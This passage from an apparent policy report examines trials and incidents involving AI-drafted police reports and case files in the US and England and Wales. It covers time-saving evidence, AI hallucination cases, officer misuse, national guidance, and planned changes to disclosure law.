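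Software can probably judge whether a stop was legal. Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, trained a language model on 41,332 American stops that lawyers had classified, and it identified illegal stops with 88% accuracy. But good feedback may not change what officers do. In an earlier randomised experiment on stop-and-search training, the College of Policing found small improvements in officers' knowledge and attitudes but no effect on the quality of their written grounds or on arrest rates.

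### The randomised trial in New Hampshire

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the first randomised trial of AI-drafted police reports, run in the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, and 43 to write reports as usual. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model, GPT-4 at the time, turns the transcript into a narrative for the officer to correct and approve.

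The trial produced 755 reports in the spring of 2024. The researchers measured the time from opening each blank report to submitting it, including checking the draft and filling in the other boxes on the form. They had published their hypothesis and planned main analysis in advance, so they could not pick the method that gave the most striking result.

| Reports analysed | Time without AI | Estimated effect of AI | 95% confidence interval |
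|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes less | 107 minutes less to 48 more |
| All 755, on a logarithmic scale | 43 minutes | 2% less | 20% less to 20% more |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes more | 4 minutes less to 10 more |
| Only those under an hour | 30 minutes | No real difference | 3 minutes less to 4 more |

The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Adams and colleagues published. Their main analysis, in the top row, cannot rule out a saving of well over an hour, so it is much weaker evidence than the headline of "no time saved" suggests. They had planned the trial expecting times to have a standard deviation of 47 minutes, as in the department's past records. The standard deviation in the trial was 519 minutes, presumably because officers left a few reports open for days.

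The other rows are more informative. On a logarithmic scale, which compares proportions and so keeps a few very long times from dominating the result, a saving of more than about 20% is unlikely. Dropping the longest reports gives a narrower range, but could hide a benefit if the tool mainly helped with those. A further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect. The trial could have missed a small saving, but it would have detected the 82% saving that Axon had advertised.

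Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Adams, a former police officer, had expected Draft One to save time. He and his colleagues suggest two reasons why it did not. Officers already used templates for common incidents, and correcting a draft may take about as long as completing a template. Draft One also wrote only the narrative, but much of the work is entering a record for every witness, suspect and piece of property.

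### Why officers thought they had saved time

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of the officers who used Draft One in the trial believed it had saved them time. Adams said flatly in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that they were wrong. The trial does not quite show that, because it estimated an average effect, and some officers may have saved time while others lost it. About nine reports per officer were too few to tell reliably which officers had saved time.

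Still, the trial is a good reason to distrust time savings that officers estimate themselves. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), officers using a different tool estimated that it saved them 21.93 minutes a report, or 41.81% of their usual time. That implies a usual time of about 52 minutes, close to the 55 minutes in Manchester's past records. If Draft One had saved that much, the trial would very probably have detected it.

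American departments' own results conflict. Fort Collins, Colorado, which supplied the 82% figure in Axon's testimonial, also reported an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without, a saving of 65%, according to KQED. Officers may have chosen the tool for simple incidents, or the department may have timed only the narrative. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months, did not find the "significant time savings" they had hoped for, and decided not to go ahead, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024).

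Hertfordshire tested ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from video interviews. Most of the officers who had used it told Walley and Glasspoole-Bird that it had sped up their work, but the control room's data showed that incidents took an average of 18.5 minutes longer.

The increase was much larger than average for calls that became investigations. These calls took six minutes longer and the administration afterwards took 48 minutes longer, a total of 54. For calls that did not involve a crime, the total increase was 14 minutes. The two totals give an average of 18.5 minutes if about 11% of calls became investigations, which matches the share that needed a statement. ADA therefore seems to have added nearly an hour to the incidents where its main product was needed.

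This was not a randomised trial, and officers were still helping to develop the software. The longer calls may also reflect more careful questioning, as Walley and Glasspoole-Bird suggest. An officer with dyslexia described a "huge" saving, while experienced writers tended to spend longer correcting the drafts. A force might therefore do better to offer such a tool to officers who struggle with writing than to make everyone use it.

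Doctors have had somewhat better results. In a 2026 study, AI note-taking saved clinicians about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time, or just under 3%, according to a summary by Adams quoted by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts of 24 reports about as highly as their own work but noticed no significant time saving, because they were responsible for the contents and had to check everything.

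Much of this research used older models, and a current model would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2024. Better drafts should reduce the time spent correcting them, but not the time spent on data entry, and an officer who has to sign a statement still has to read it. In December 2026, *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) still summarised the studies as showing no time savings, and errors even when officers review the drafts.

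### Whether reviewers notice what is wrong

Adams and other researchers later tested how well experienced supervisors carry out the human check that police policies rely on. They asked 92 American officers to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial. The officers were all sergeants or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. AI had helped to draft 20 of the reports, but the officers did not know which.

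The raters did no better than chance at guessing which reports were written with AI. They rated the two kinds of report about equally overall but marked the AI reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

The accuracy result is suggestive at best. Its p-value is 0.038, but the reviewers rated six qualities, and six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about a quarter of the time. All six ratings were lower for the AI reports, though a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the footage.

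The approval rates are more worrying, because reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in each group even though they rated the AI reports lower for accuracy and completeness. The lower completeness marks made sense, since the software worked only from sound and could not know what an officer had seen. The ACLU takes the ratings as evidence that the AI's polished writing does not fool experienced managers, but a manager who senses a problem and signs anyway provides little protection. The reviewers did not approve reports automatically, since they rejected about 78% of them, but their rejections did not follow the weaknesses that AI introduced.

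Supervisors in the Manchester department told Boehme and colleagues that AI had noticeably improved the quality and completeness of reports, but they presumably knew about the trial. Reviewers who did not know which reports were AI-assisted found no such improvement. A force that asks its own sergeants whether its files have improved may therefore get a misleading answer.

Draft One has an optional feature that inserts absurd sentences into drafts to test whether officers are reading them. Most agencies leave it off, according to Techdirt's *ACLU Points Out More Problems With AI-Generated Police Reports*. It would be an easy way to catch officers who do not read their drafts at all, but an officer could remove every absurd sentence and still miss ADA's invented line about having "no obstructions to my view".

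Mistakes are often subtle. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared an officer's statement with ADA's statement from the same domestic abuse interview. In the officer's version, the suspect knocked the phone out of the victim's hand when she called 999. In ADA's version, he took the phone and disconnected the call. Either could be true, so a supervisor who reads only the AI statement has no reason to question that sentence.

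Officers who check a draft instead of writing the report themselves may also remember the case less well. Adams told RTI International that people remember a report they wrote much better than one they read, and he thinks replacing writing with reviewing will very likely reduce recall. This is his opinion, and neither he nor his colleagues have tested it on officers using Draft One. He suggests that officers make notes or dictate an account first, have the model organise it, then edit every sentence. That seems sensible, though it would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

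### What carries over to England and Wales

The file for the pub assault contains far more than an American patrol report, which is mainly one officer's account of one incident. Draft One might help the officer write up her arrival at the pub, but that is a small part of her 14 hours or so. The New Hampshire result therefore has little bearing on redaction or on searching a phone download.

It is much more relevant to summaries and statements, because in either country the officer has to understand the result and vouch for it. Some of the differences make savings less likely in England and Wales. A summary for a prosecutor draws on several people's accounts, so the officer has more to reread, and in Hertfordshire's trial each case that went to court produced at least three extra documents for officers to disclose and perhaps redact. But English files also repeat the same information in many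 places, and a tool that filled in every form from one checked record could spare officers the data entry that Draft One left them to do.

Essex Police is testing the same product, Draft One, and could provide a direct comparison. According to the Essex Data Ethics Committee, by June 2026 the force had consulted the CPS nationally and locally and was ready to test it in live conditions. The force could repeat the New Hampshire trial with a newer model and English paperwork by giving Draft One to a random half of the officers willing to use it. This would cost little more than the analysis.

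### Copilot in the civil service

The government has tested Copilot, an assistant police forces are also adopting, on its own staff. Civil servants in a cross-government trial estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated a daily saving of 19 minutes. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that Copilot had made its staff more productive.

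These findings can all be true. In a 7.5-hour day, saving 26 minutes is about 6% and saving 19 minutes is about 4%. Even if staff spent all the saved time on extra work, output would rise by only a few percent, which is hard to detect in jobs where output isn't measured. The Business and Trade result is therefore weak evidence that there was no gain, but it does mean that nobody should treat the 26 minutes as a gain in output.

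Saving time on a task may also fail to increase output, for several reasons. Someone who drafts an email five minutes faster may spend those minutes improving it, or send two more emails that colleagues then have to read. The time saved may come in pieces too short for any other task. Work can also depend on somebody else. If the officer in the pub case finishes her summary on Monday instead of Tuesday but the dentist's notes arrive three weeks later, the file reaches the CPS no sooner.

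### A trial for case files

PoliceAI's pilots in up to ten forces are the obvious place for a decisive trial. The College of Policing advises that a product meant for national rollout "will almost certainly need independent evaluation". An outside team, such as one from a university, should publish its measures and planned analysis before the first file enters the trial, as Adams and colleagues did.

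It would be better to randomise teams than individual officers. Officers on one team share supervisors, templates and tips, so those without the tool would soon pick up habits from those with it. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get the tool at once, and the rest would get it six months or a year later.

The main measure should be total working time per file: gathering and uploading material, drafting, checking, the supervisor's review, disclosure, and any rework after the CPS sends the file back. It should include civilian staff's time, or a force could appear to save time by moving work from officers to civilians. The very wide spread of times in New Hampshire shows that computer records should be combined with short time sheets, so that a report left open over a weekend is not counted as 60 hours of writing.

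The trial would have to be fairly large. In Manchester's past records, the standard deviation of report times was 86% of the mean. If case files vary as much around 14 hours, their standard deviation is about 12 hours. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real saving at the 5% significance level:

files needed in each group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ hours saved)²

Files from the same team resemble one another, so each adds less information than an unrelated file would. With 50 files from each team and a correlation of 0.05 between files from the same team, a trial needs 3.45 times as many files as it would if they were all unrelated. The 0.05 is a guess, which early data from the pilots could replace.

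| Saving to detect | Hours per file | Files if all were unrelated | Files if allocated by team | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 2,340 | 8,080 | About 160 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 590 | 2,020 | About 40 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 260 | 900 | About 18 |

Ten average forces send about 42,000 files a year for charging decisions, enough for even the largest of these trials. Detecting a 20% saving would take about four teams in each force, or fewer if the trial used records of each team's earlier times. If the saving were too small for such a trial to detect, it would probably also be too small to support much of the national forecast.

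The researchers should compare all the teams given the tool, whether or not their officers used it, with all the teams still waiting for it. This comparison estimates the effect a chief constable could expect from buying the tool, since some officers may not use it. The researchers should also record each change of model, because a supplier could replace the software during the trial.

Prosecutors should mark a random sample of files for quality without knowing which teams had AI. Detecting a rise from 40.6% to 50.6% in the share of files meeting the National File Standard would take about 770 files, before allowing for similarities between files from the same team. Two prosecutors should mark each file separately, because prosecutors' ordinary assessments are unreliable. Each should then guess whether the file involved AI, since accurate guesses would show that the marking was not really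 blind.

To measure accuracy, another group of reviewers should compare a smaller sample of summaries and schedules with the original statements, messages and recordings. They would count invented facts, altered facts and omissions, with separate figures for anything that might help the defence. They should do the same for files written without AI.

Court outcomes would take longer to measure, perhaps two years for Crown Court cases. The researchers could track returned files, charging decisions, early guilty pleas, late disclosure and cases that collapse because of disclosure failures. They should be wary of treating more convictions as a success. If the software left the victim's threats out of the schedule in the pub case, the suspect might well plead guilty, and the conviction would be counted as a benefit of the tool. Such failures are too rare and too well hidden to show up in court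 statistics, so the researchers would have to find them through the comparison with the original material.

The government wants the tools in all forces during 2027, before most of those cases would finish. It could still get results on file quality and time within months, and let some teams wait for the tools while the court results come in. The researchers would need all ten forces to record the same things in the same way to combine their results. *Beyond Responsible AI*, from the Society of Evidence Based Policing, asks for something similar in its proposal for common reporting standards.

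## The West Midlands error, the Derbyshire investigation and the pause on court statements

A few cases from 2025 and 2026 show how AI errors can get past the people who check police documents in England and Wales, but no trial has yet measured how often this happens. The best documented case concerns a football match.

### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police briefed the city's safety advisory group, which covers public events. On 16 October the group advised Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The advice drew heavy criticism, so the group's chair asked the force to put its evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

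The written report referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never happened. Cooke (2026) quotes the sentence in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, his letter to the Home Secretary as Chief Inspector of Constabulary. Thorne misidentifies the match as an earlier one between Villa and Maccabi, and says there was disorder at it, which the quoted sentence does not mention.

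One interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. He repeated this to MPs on 6 January 2026 and blamed a Google search. On 14 January, the day the government published Cooke's letter, he apologised to the MPs and admitted that the source was Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

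Several people could have caught the error. Whoever ran the search could have checked a list of fixtures for the match. The silver commander, who was in charge of tactical planning, wrote the report, apparently with approval from the top of the force. West Midlands Police's intelligence structure should validate this kind of material, but some of the report bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban* adds that an ethics panel had questioned weeks earlier whether the force should use AI.

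Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only one, the match, to Copilot. Another was the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Nobody had recorded the Dutch briefing, and the West Midlands officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after turning them into an email. Confirmation bias can make officers who expect trouble from a group of fans less likely to check claims that fit that expectation, and Cooke concluded that it had influenced the force's assessments.

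Copilot's role later proved larger than Cooke's letter suggested. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Home Affairs Committee said in February it had seen confidential evidence about the force's other claims, and that Copilot was behind more of them. LBC reported that the committee also found the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

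The invented match probably did not cause the original advice, which came eight days before the written report. Cooke found that the force's oral briefing on 16 October did not mention the match, though he thought the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind. But the chair had said the group would use the report to reconsider the issue, so a false statement in it could have helped to keep the ban in place. The report also contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted, and somebody then leaked it to the media.

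The Home Secretary told Parliament that Guildford no longer had her confidence, and he retired early in January. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police, is examining whether he and three other officers and staff committed gross misconduct. Its investigation was still under way in September, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). West Midlands Police has banned AI from similar intelligence work. In their full report, the inspectors recommended that chief constables set up robust checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that officers prepare with AI.

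The force's report was not a criminal case file. Nobody was facing a charge, so no prosecutor reviewed it and no defence lawyer was entitled to see the material behind it. More people read a case file, although the inspectorates' findings on supervisors suggest that some of them would have missed the error about the match too.

Guildford's denial is arguably more worrying for criminal cases than the error itself. Whatever the reason, a chief constable wrongly told MPs that his force had not used AI in a document that was already national news. A defence lawyer who asked the same question about an ordinary assault file could easily get a wrong answer too.

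### The allegations in Derbyshire

In June 2026, Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into an allegation that an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases", according to the force's statement in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The force did not name the officer, the software or the cases. It had taken the officer off frontline duties but had made no arrests. The CPS was contacting defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected.

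Thorne reported in August that several rape convictions were under review, which does not mean that they are unsafe. He wrote that a detective was alleged to have told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. No one had been charged over this by then, and there is no public sign of charges since, or of the review's outcome.

The pub assault helps show why prosecutors would take such an allegation seriously. Suppose an officer told a language model to make the strongest possible case for charging the man who threw the punch. The model could write a summary that was true in every sentence but left out the raised glass and the victim's threats. The prosecutor would see the summary but not the instruction, and would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

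The IOPC is also investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for possible gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which cites the BBC, reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information. The force referred the matter to the IOPC on 23 June after an internal review, and the investigation covers May 2025 to June 2026. The IOPC had made no finding by late October. The detective seems to be a different person from the officer in the criminal investigation, but the source for this, Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, is only a brief unsigned summary.

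Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. A detective probably could not summarise much of a live case without breaking that condition.

### A statement written to make the judge weep

In one case, a court has already established what an officer did. The Court of Appeal gave judgment in *R v Jerome Gibson* on 22 September 2026, and *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the judgment in detail. Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and was sentenced to 44 months in prison. One of his grounds of appeal was that a police officer had used AI to write the victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the court how a crime has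 affected them.

The officer had given Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". He wanted it to meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline, and told Copilot the goal was the highest sentence and a statement that would make a judge weep.

The court called this "deplorable" but did not reduce the sentence. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only two facts from it: that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview, and the Court of Appeal was satisfied that the AI had not invented either. The officer is under investigation over this and other cases. Dolan and Hill do not name him or his force.

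The problem in *Gibson* was therefore the officer's request rather than hallucination. The officer asked Copilot for a statement that would increase the sentence, and Copilot supplied one. A supervisor who compared each fact in it with the interview might have found nothing wrong. Dolan and Hill argue that the court was criticising the corruption of the evidence rather than the technology. The officer could have written an equally tear-jerking statement by hand, and the court would then have had no prompt to quote.

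### What PoliceAI paused in June

Within about a week in June, PoliceAI opened (on the 10th), Derbyshire announced its criminal investigation, and PoliceAI's interim head, Alex Murray, revealed that he had told some forces to stop using certain AI tools.

Murray told the Financial Times that several forces had started using commercial AI for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed it, and that he had intervened to halt some of this use, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. "We need to slow it down a bit," he said. IBTimes UK describes the intervention as an order to forces across England and Wales, but Police Professional says it applied to "several forces", which fits better with Murray's account of intervening in some cases. PoliceAI has no published power to enforce the pause, so it presumably depends on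 chief constables agreeing to it.

The pause covers drafting court statements with commercial tools, but its exact scope is unclear because PoliceAI does not appear to have published the instruction. Murray still favoured using AI to analyse CCTV, go through large volumes of digital evidence and spare officers from viewing child abuse images. He did not object to forces using Copilot for other work, as long as they checked everything it produced.

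It is unclear whether the pause covers disclosure schedules. Thorne, IBTimes UK and Police Professional do not list them among the paused uses, though "other criminal justice work" could include them. In July, PoliceAI still planned to run its own pilot of software to describe unused material.

The pause is technically consistent with the pilots announced the same week, since Murray objected to forces using tools on real cases before anyone had assessed them, and a pilot is a way of assessing them. But the two are hard to fit into the same timetable, because the government wants case file tools in all forces in 2027, while PoliceAI's own head thinks some forces have already gone too fast with software that does part of the same job. It is also unclear how the pause affects Essex Police, which was ready in June to test Draft One on its officers' statements.

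Murray wants AI in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". That is a poor specification for software, because a jury applies the standard to all the evidence against a defendant, whereas a tool needs a maximum rate for each kind of error. As with redaction, small error rates add up. If errors are independent, a tool that gets 99% of facts right would make at least one error in about 18% of statements containing 20 facts, against about 2% at 99.9%. PoliceAI will have to decide which rate is acceptable, and whether it applies before or after an officer has checked the draft.

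There is no sign that PoliceAI has lifted the pause. Thorne's August article still described the pause as current when Nation.Cymru republished it on 24 October, but a reprint is weak evidence. A national rule from late August is better evidence, because it keeps much the same restriction for Copilot.

### Use, check, own

On 25 August, the College of Policing released an online Copilot course for all officers and staff, developed with PoliceAI. According to the College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), the course takes about ten minutes and teaches one principle, "Use. Check. Own." Officers may use Copilot for administrative and knowledge-based tasks, must check its output, and remain accountable for that output. They should ask where a claim comes from, whether it makes sense, and what would happen if they relied on it.

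The first check would have caught the invented match, because it had no real source. The second would probably have missed it, because a match between West Ham and Maccabi is plausible. None of the three checks is much use for finding omissions.

The course also bars officers from using Copilot to "create, review, edit or generate" material that forms part of the evidential process without specific approval under "the relevant governance arrangements". This is broad enough to cover tidying the grammar in a witness statement. The College's announcement does not explain who can give approval or how they should decide. The rule is about Copilot, so an officer who used another chatbot would have to look to the force's own policy.

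Kent Police (2026) had published a much more detailed procedure in January. It divides tasks into those that create or improve evidence and those that analyse it. Officers may not use Copilot on the "MG" forms, the standard forms that make up a case file. These include the witness statement and the disclosure schedule, so the position on schedules was clear, at least in Kent. Kent attributed the ban to CPS guidance, so that guidance was already in place about five months before Murray's intervention.

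| Task for Copilot | Kent's procedure, January 2026 | National course, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or improving a witness statement | Barred | Barred without specific approval |
| Writing or improving a disclosure schedule | Barred | Barred without specific approval |
| Making a timeline from witness statements for a briefing | Allowed, with checking and disclosure | Unclear, as the rule also covers "review" |
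| Searching evidence for lines of enquiry | Allowed, with checking and disclosure | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Turning a recorded meeting into a list of actions | Allowed, with checking | Apparently allowed, with checking |

Kent allows the timeline and the search because it considers that neither affects the "evidential chain". This seems too optimistic, because a mistake in the timeline could affect the suspect's interview, which is evidence. If Copilot put the pub victim's angry message before the punch instead of after it, the officer might ask the wrong questions. Kent reduces the risk by requiring officers to check the analysis and to list any relevant output on the unused material schedule, which gives the defence a chance to find the mistake.

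The rules also differ between forces. Kent's procedure would allow an officer to upload four witness statements to Copilot to make a timeline. Doing the same in Derbyshire would probably break the conditions that force set in 2025, because witness statements are full of personal and operational information. Kent's reasoning is that the data stays inside the force's secure systems. A national rule on whether officers can upload witness statements would be useful to them.

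PoliceAI planned to open its centre of excellence for Copilot in the autumn, with Kent as a partner. Kent reviews its procedure every three months and was still discussing case files with the CPS in January, so it may since have relaxed the ban. According to the procedure, both people and Copilot reviewed the text before publication.

### Three kinds of failure

Murray told the Financial Times that all forces have a good policy on Copilot and that each would tell officers to check everything it produces. Checking is a good way to deal with mistakes, but it does little about some of the other problems that have occurred.

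| Failure | Example | Main safeguard | Weakness of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | The invented West Ham match | A second person compares each claim with its original source | It takes time and can miss omissions |
| Deliberate misuse | The victim's statement in *Gibson* | The force keeps and audits prompts, and discloses them where relevant | It works only for tools on the force's own systems |
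| Unapproved use | Court statements that forces drafted with unassessed tools | The force lists approved uses and blocks other tools | Staff may find a way round the block |

A second person helps catch accidental errors because the writer may already believe the claim. Reviewers often miss plausible mistakes, so the checker needs the original document as well as the draft. A force could make checking quicker by requiring a source next to every factual claim. In the West Midlands report, the West Ham match would have had either no source listed or "Copilot" listed as the source.

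A rule that tells officers to check their work offers no protection against deliberate misuse of AI, because the officer misusing it is also the one responsible for checking the result. Ten minutes of training would not help much either, since the officer in *Gibson* knew exactly what he wanted. Somebody else has to be able to see the prompts. In Kent, authorised staff can view officers' Copilot prompts through another Microsoft product. Officers can see their chats for only 60 days, but the prompt history is kept as long as their emails. The retention period matters because a defendant may not question a statement until an appeal a year or more later.

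Unapproved use is a problem even when the document is accurate, because nobody has tested the tool for that work and the defence may never learn that the officer used it. Approving the software does not solve this, because the same program can be suitable for minutes but not for evidence. Derbyshire, for example, had approved Copilot only for some tasks and some data.

Blocking other tools can also backfire if staff find ways round the restrictions. The Daily News summary reports that Gloucestershire dismissed a member of staff who had repeatedly bypassed security restrictions to use chatbots for police work. Someone who types case details into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record that the force can audit. Staff would probably do this less if forces gave them an approved tool good enough for routine work.

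### How common these failures are

These cases show that checks can fail, including on a document with senior approval, but they give almost no indication of how often. Journalists, inspectors and judges looked closely at these documents because something had already seemed wrong, and nobody has published the total number of AI-assisted documents that forces produce. Ten known failures would be much more alarming among 1,000 documents than among a million.

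The reassuring evidence is equally limited. Dorset Police found no disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI between January 2023 and the end of May 2026. Murray said in June that he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI. Both statements cover only problems that somebody had noticed. A defendant who pleads guilty may never challenge the paperwork, and before June few defence lawyers had much reason to ask whether a chatbot had written a statement.

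A random audit would give a much better answer. Inspectors could take 300 recent case files at random, check the Copilot prompts of the officers involved, and compare the documents with the original material. If they found no misuse, the true rate would probably be below 1%. That limit would be useful, but 1% of about 180,000 files a year is still up to 1,800 affected files, so PoliceAI might want a larger sample.

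Many forces could do this for Copilot without buying anything if their systems keep prompts as Kent's do, but the rules may stop them. Kent's procedure allows staff to look at an officer's prompts only when there is a business need, and gives a misconduct investigation as an example. Unless a force decides that random checks are also a business need, it will mostly read the prompts of officers it already suspects.

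## What the law requires and how it may change

The law on disclosure applies to a case file whether an officer or a language model drafted it. The main statute is the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, which Parliament passed after failures to disclose evidence contributed to several miscarriages of justice. A code of practice under the Act sets out what investigators must record and keep, and the Attorney General's guidelines explain how to apply the rules.

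### The duties in an ordinary case

The officer investigating the pub assault must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. He says he was defending himself, so she must look for signs that he was. She must also keep any material that may be relevant under the code's broad definition. *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime*, the Home Office's July 2026 response to two reviews, explains that material is relevant if it seems to have some bearing on the offence, the people under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not affect the case. Under the code, she must also keep drafts of a witness statement that differ from the final version, which matters a good deal if software wrote the first draft.

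The disclosure officer lists the unused material on the schedules and points out anything that may meet the disclosure test. The prosecution must disclose whatever "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" its case or helping the defence. The test is objective, so a victim's threats can meet it even if the officer is sure the victim was joking.

The duty lasts until the case ends. If the suspect's lawyer later says that one witness owes the victim money, the prosecution would have to review the unused material again with that in mind. A search that had ranked the messages by relevance to self-defence would need to be rerun.

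The prosecution of Liam Allan, a student accused of rape, is probably the best-known recent disclosure failure. He spent almost two years on bail, and his trial at Croydon Crown Court had begun in December 2017 when his lawyers received tens of thousands of messages from the complainant's phone. Some of them contradicted the allegations, and the prosecution dropped the case. The Metropolitan Police had held the messages all along. Software might have found the important messages in minutes, but only if somebody had set it to search for evidence against the allegations.

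### What the law already allows

The law already allows prosecutors to use search software. In *R v R* (2015), the Court of Appeal accepted that prosecutors in a very large case need not read every item and could use sampling, keywords and other search tools. The Serious Fraud Office has relied on such tools for years.

The code itself has not specified whether technology can replace a person reading line by line, according to *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (Eddison-Cook, 2026). Eddison-Cook is a solicitor at Peters & Peters, which defends people in fraud investigations. He sees the planned change partly as bringing the law into line with practice, but also as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify material without any human review.

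That second description is a little strong, because a keyword search also leaves some documents unread. However, a keyword search is easier to check. A defence lawyer can read the list of keywords and notice that "glass" is missing, but would find it much harder to work out why a language model missed a message about a glass.

### The Fisher review and the July response

Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister who specialises in financial crime, published the first part of his review of disclosure in March 2025. According to Swift, Kelly and Bhadelia in *Disclosure in the digital age*, he concluded that the structure of the regime was sound. He argued that police and prosecutors should use better technology and explain earlier how they plan to handle disclosure. He rejected the "keys to the warehouse" approach, in which the defence would get all the unused material and search it.

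The government replied on 14 July 2026. It accepted 35 of his 45 recommendations, by the count in Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026), though it accepted some only partly or "in principle".

| Fisher's recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| State in the code that nobody has to review every item by hand | Agreed |
| Set up a group to assess disclosure technology | Agreed, as a forum with two separate memberships |
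| Write a protocol on AI for all the agencies | Agreed |
| Consider buying technology centrally | Agreed, through the planned National Police Service |
| Create an intensive disclosure regime for the hardest cases | Will explore a pilot |
| Have an officer certify that the software was set up and used properly | Prefers assurance by the whole organisation |
| Let police send unredacted files to the CPS for charging decisions | Supports the aim, but is pursuing other methods |

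In its press announcement, the Home Office described the main change as "legislating to allow the use of AI". In the response, though, the government commits to updating the code of practice, which ministers can do by an order put before Parliament, without a new Act. The revised code would let technology help find relevant material and identify what may meet the disclosure test. The government described technology as an aid to professional judgement, not a substitute for it.

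It is less clear how far this would apply to everyday cases. Fisher's wording on the disclosure test refers to cases with "a large volume of material". A fraud with four million documents qualifies, but the pub case, where the victim's phone holds several thousand messages, might not. The new code should settle this, because ordinary assaults are far more common than large frauds.

The forum will have one group for police and other operational bodies, and another that adds judges and defence representatives. The operational group will deal with standards for deploying and configuring tools, while the wider group is mainly for transparency and confidence. Defence lawyers could therefore learn about a standard after the police have largely agreed it. The press announcement listed police, judges, prosecutors and government as members of the forum, but not the defence.

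The intensive disclosure regime would give the defence much more information. Under Fisher's plan, a judge could place a case in the regime after hearing both sides. The prosecution would then give the court full details of how it had configured and operated any advanced technology. The defence would have to say whether it agreed with the search methods, and the judge could hold a special hearing to decide what the defence should be told about the software and perhaps what access it should have. The government has promised only to explore a pilot, and will look at similar measures at Southwark Crown Court. Nobody would use this procedure for a case like the pub assault, so it would not help with most of the files that PoliceAI wants its tools to speed up.

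### What has followed since July

The most important new document is the CPS's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026), which replaced the sixth edition on 17 November. It includes lighter disclosure requirements for magistrates' court cases, but these are not yet in force. They depend on changes to the code and the Attorney General's guidelines, and on an assessment of whether each area is ready. Until they take effect, officers must do the same work before charge in those cases as under the sixth edition.

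By early December there was no sign of the revised code or of a bill on AI in disclosure. The protocol on AI also seems unfinished, but police and the CPS already have a joint operating procedure for AI in investigations, which the government plans to build on.

Eddison-Cook warned in August that lawyers should expect to see these tools in live cases well before the code and guidance are final, and PoliceAI's timetable supports this. If its pilots start before the new code, the old one will apply to them. Using software to help an officer search is probably lawful under the old code, but a force would take a bigger risk if it treated everything the software left out as irrelevant.

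### Changing the rules instead of automating the work

Officers would save even more time if they did not have to redact the file at all. Officers interviewed for the government's *Progression of cases submitted by the police to the CPS* found redaction and disclosure the most contentious parts of preparing a file. About a fifth of files end with no further action, so the defence never receives them, but officers have usually already redacted them.

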